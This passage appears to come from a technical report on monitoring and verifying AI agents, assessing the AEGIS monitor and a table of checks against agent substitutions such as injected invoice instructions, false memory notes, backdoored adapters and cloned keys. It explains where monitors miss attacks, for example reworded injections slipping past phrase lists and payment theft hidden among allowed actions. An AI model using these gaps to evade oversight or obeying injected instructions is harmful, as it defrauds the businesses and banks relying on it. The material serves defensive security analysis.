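| AEGIS without any one of its four special checks | 3 of 4 |
| AEGIS with rules about file locations only | 0 of 4 |
| Filter for outgoing data, file monitoring, or strict sandbox | 2 of 4 each |
| Statistical analysis of each agent separately | 0 of 4 |

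Each attack has its own special check, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how AEGIS would handle a fifth attack. One of the checks is a list of known injection phrases, and without it, AEGIS missed the compromised tool in this setting. Li and colleagues themselves criticise such lists because attackers can reword their instructions. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but by the formula above, up to 7% of harmless actions could still cause one, even if these 42 were a random sample.

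For the invoice agent, a profile would allow access only to the invoice folder, the purchase orders and the bank. This would catch an injected instruction to send the supplier list to a stranger, but it would miss the theft at the start of this section, because the agent read an invoice, saved a note and sent a payment instruction to the bank, all of which its job requires. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. To catch the theft, the profile would need a rule that payments go only to accounts on the staff's list, and the monitor would have to read the contents of each payment instruction.

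Timing is also more of a problem for payments than for large data transfers, because a payment can be sent in half a second. The bank could hold each instruction until the next clean report arrives. AEGIS also relies on the kernel and the program that collects the reports, both of which the wholesaler controls. The bank would need a TEE that measures them along with the agent.

### What each check detects

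The table assumes that the bank uses each check alone. "Key" means a signature over the bank's nonce, and "file hashes" means hashes the wholesaler computes. Attestation covers all eight leaves of the agent's tree. In an output test, an auditor sends its own invoices and looks at the decisions. A cell that begins with "if" means the check detects the substitution only under that assumption. Substitutions that every check misses need other safeguards, such as a common log for clones and an expiring mandate for a new owner.

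| Substitution | Key | File hashes | Attestation | Execution proof | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor without the key | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Other software behind the genuine key | Missed | If the wholesaler is honest | If the hardware is sound | If it covers the model and prompt | If a decision differs |
| Component changed after start-up | Missed | If the wholesaler is honest | If the runtime hashes it again | If it covers the component | If a decision differs |
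| Provider swaps the model behind its API | Missed | Missed | If it covers the provider's server | If it covers the provider's model | If a decision differs |
| Clone with the same key | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| False note in memory | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | If a test involves the note |
| Hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
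| Remote tool with new code | Missed | Missed | If it covers the tool's server | If it covers the tool's code | If a test exposes the change |
| Backdoor in the registered adapter | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | If a test contains the trigger |
| Same key and software, new owner or thief | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
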